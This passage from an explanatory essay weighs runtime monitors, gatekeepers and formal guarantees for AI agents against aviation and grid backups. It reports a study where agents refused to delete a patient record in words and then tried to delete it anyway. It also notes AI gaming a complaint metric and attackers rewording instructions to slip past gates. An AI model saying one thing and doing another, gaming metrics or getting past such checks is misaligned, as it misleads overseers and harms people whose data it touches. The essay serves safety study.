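| Electricity grid | Setting a power station's output slightly too low | Disconnecting a district where people depend on medical equipment |
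| Supply chain | Ordering too little of a medicine while stocks last | Destroying the last batch of a medicine |
| Clinical trial | Choosing a poor design before the first patient enrols | Giving a dose, or revealing which patients received the drug |
| 5G network | Assigning a phone a poor channel, which the network can soon change | Dropping an emergency call |

The margin varies enormously. Suppose a grid supplies 30 gigawatts, and the spinning parts of its generators store enough energy to sustain that output for four seconds. If 1 gigawatt of supply disappears, the generators slow down as they make up the difference. With no other response, the grid's frequency would fall from 50 to 49.5 hertz in about 2.4 seconds, which is enough time for an automatic reserve to respond but too little for a person.

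A warehouse allows much more time. The same d/L bound applies, with doses in place of metres. If the warehouse holds 600 doses of a medicine and hospitals take at most 30 a day, the stock will last at least 20 days. If an emergency delivery takes 12 days, the staff have at least 8 days to notice that an AI system has ordered too little.

The grid and the warehouse suit a design with a backup because something physical limits how fast a mistake can grow. A clinical trial has no such limit once a patient has taken a dose, but the organisers can create one by treating a single patient first and waiting before treating the next. This protects the later patients, though the first still depends on a correct decision before the dose.

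ARIA has since changed direction. The programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an updated plan from May 2026 that concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and on applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, though the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Grids, supply chains and trial design remain on its list of possible demonstrations. ARIA says it changed the plan because AI progressed faster than it had projected.

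Eight new projects will receive £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Software is well suited to proof before release because a developer can usually wait for the proof, and some requirements are easy to state exactly, such as that a sandbox lets no data out except through one channel. One aim of the projects is to contain AI agents, and a proven sandbox would help with that. But with fewer projects on physical systems, the programme will probably produce less evidence about gatekeepers that work alongside a physical backup, where experience with vehicles would have been most relevant.

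### Can anyone model the effects?

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough outside closed, well-understood settings. They also complain that supporters talk about closed settings when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about general-purpose AI when explaining why guarantees are needed.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the first objection, arguing that a model can be uncertain and still support a guarantee. For example, it can list everything a person might do rather than predict what the person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. An engineer uses the same method when assuming that a car's brakes will deliver between 4 and 6 m/s² of deceleration.

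This works for an email if the specification concerns disclosure. The recipient might forward the message to anyone, so the model should include that possibility, and the gate should refuse any email that contains another customer's medical details. It works badly for preventing misunderstanding of the sentence about when a refund will arrive, because some conceivable reader would misunderstand almost any wording. A gate that allowed for every reader would provide a sound guarantee, but it would refuse nearly every email and make the agent useless.

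Their second argument is that if an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to predict the world well enough to build an accurate model. This is somewhat convincing for an AI that deliberately does harm through a long, complicated plan, but an AI can cause an accident without that ability. For example, the support agent can send one Mrs Garcia's details to the other without being able to predict anything about either of them.

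They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it helps when something goes wrong because investigators can see which assumption failed, but it doesn't make the model any easier to build.

Harm is also hard to specify, as with the refund email. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. An operator could instead use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but an AI system trying to keep complaints low might do so by making it harder to complain.

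Safety is easier to specify for a vehicle than for an AI agent that writes emails. Engineers can't define correct pedestrian recognition for every possible image, but they can define a collision. They can therefore specify safety for the whole car, though not for its vision system. Looking at the whole system doesn't help in the same way with the text of an email, because the harm happens outside the system, in the reader's life.

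Some supporters accept that their approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. For other problems, they point to Black-Box Simplex, in which a verifier only has to show that the system can still recover after the next step or two. This is much easier than proving a whole plan safe, and it could save a lot of work for a grid or a robot, but it saves none for an action that nobody can correct.

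Engineers ordinarily combine a proof with runtime monitoring, because the proof holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check some of them. Another objection, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, is therefore a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but not about the combination.

### Simplex for language models

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* tries out a version of a method like Simplex, but leaves open how far such methods transfer to AI agents. It gave seven language models four tasks with access to files and code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some agents refused in words, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. In another, an agent worked out the average profit from a file, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns.

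The proposed safeguard compares what an agent declared with what it is about to do, and ends runs that repeat themselves. On the recorded failures, it would have caught the violations without stopping any harmless task. This is weak evidence because the set of tasks was tiny and the safeguard never ran with a live agent. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

The safeguard uses only part of Simplex. It has a monitor that can block a call or end the run, but no backup controller to restore a deleted record or complete the task safely. The monitor is enough for these two failures, because refusing the deletion and stopping the loop both leave the system in an acceptable state. It wouldn't be enough for the half-finished migration of customer accounts.

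Another way to use Simplex is to keep the language model away from the controls. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which is about vehicles and robots, gives language models and similar systems only a supporting role. They can help describe the surroundings or suggest plans, but a learned controller does the steering, with a monitor and a verified backup. The component that identifies objects should report "unknown" when it is unsure, so the rest of the system can respond cautiously. This design preserves more of what makes runtime assurance work, but it offers little to the operator of an office agent, which is useful because the language model acts.

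Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can be enough for an agent, however well designed. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. It needs three checks at different times:

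- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the first check compares the plan with the instructions and rules. It would reject a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- Once the sensors have reported, the second check tests whether the robot may act in the present conditions. It would block the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, the third check controls how it moves, for instance by limiting its speed.

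Each check depends on information that wasn't available for the previous one. If each of the three requirements has a 99% chance of holding, all three have at least a 97% chance of holding together, even if the failures never coincide. A robot that carried out 20 plans a day could then break a requirement every day or two. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem to estimate such probabilities from an agent's records, where one step affects the next, and to keep them valid as conditions change.

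Their argument is convincing for the robot, because a moving machine keeps producing information while there is still time to use it. It is less convincing for the support agent's email, because the third check has nothing to control once the email is sent. Every check has to happen before then, using the information already available.

### From the aircraft to the agent

The idea of surrounding an untrusted component with a small trusted one carries over well. Auto GCAS can rescue a pilot without detecting whether she is unconscious, distracted or confused. Likewise, a gate can stop a second refund for the same charge whatever the agent's reason for proposing it, and a sandbox can contain a program that nobody understands. But the untrusted component must not be able to bypass the trusted one. An F-16's controllers must all act through the same flight controls, whereas an agent may be able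 to reach the same database through a tool, a script or a web page.

The risk of a shared failure, as on the F-16 that lost electrical power, applies to agents too. A gate that runs on the same server as the agent can fail when the server does, so the operator has to make sure the agent can't act while the gate is unavailable.

Testing carries over to agents only in part. The 1,670 test recoveries are strong evidence because they all used the same protective system, and the same manoeuvre works whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. Agents need different recoveries for different actions, such as restoring a file, cancelling a booking or replacing a password, so an operator can learn little about one recovery from tests of another. Snapshots come closest to a general recovery, since one mechanism can undo many kinds of change to files.

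The evidence about timely switching doesn't carry over to irreversible actions. All 12 pilots were still in the air when the system took over, so the record shows that a backup can intervene between a mistake and its harm. It provides no evidence about how well a gate can screen emails before they are sent. The record is more relevant when an agent does damage gradually, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Even then, the operator needs separate evidence that the monitor can recognise what is happening, because Auto GCAS detects only flight paths that lead into the ground.

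Most of the difficulty with irreversible actions is in predicting their effects and specifying harm. The designers of Auto GCAS had a map of the terrain, well-tested physics and a definition of harm that nobody disputes. The terrain also doesn't change in response to the system. An agent may face an attacker who studies the gate and rewrites an instruction until it gets through, so a miss rate measured in one month may underestimate the rate in the next.

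The designers of a vehicle's backup can spend years improving one manoeuvre, but an operator who builds a gate for the support agent has to keep customer records accurate, list the data that must never leave the company, and find a person or system competent to read the text.
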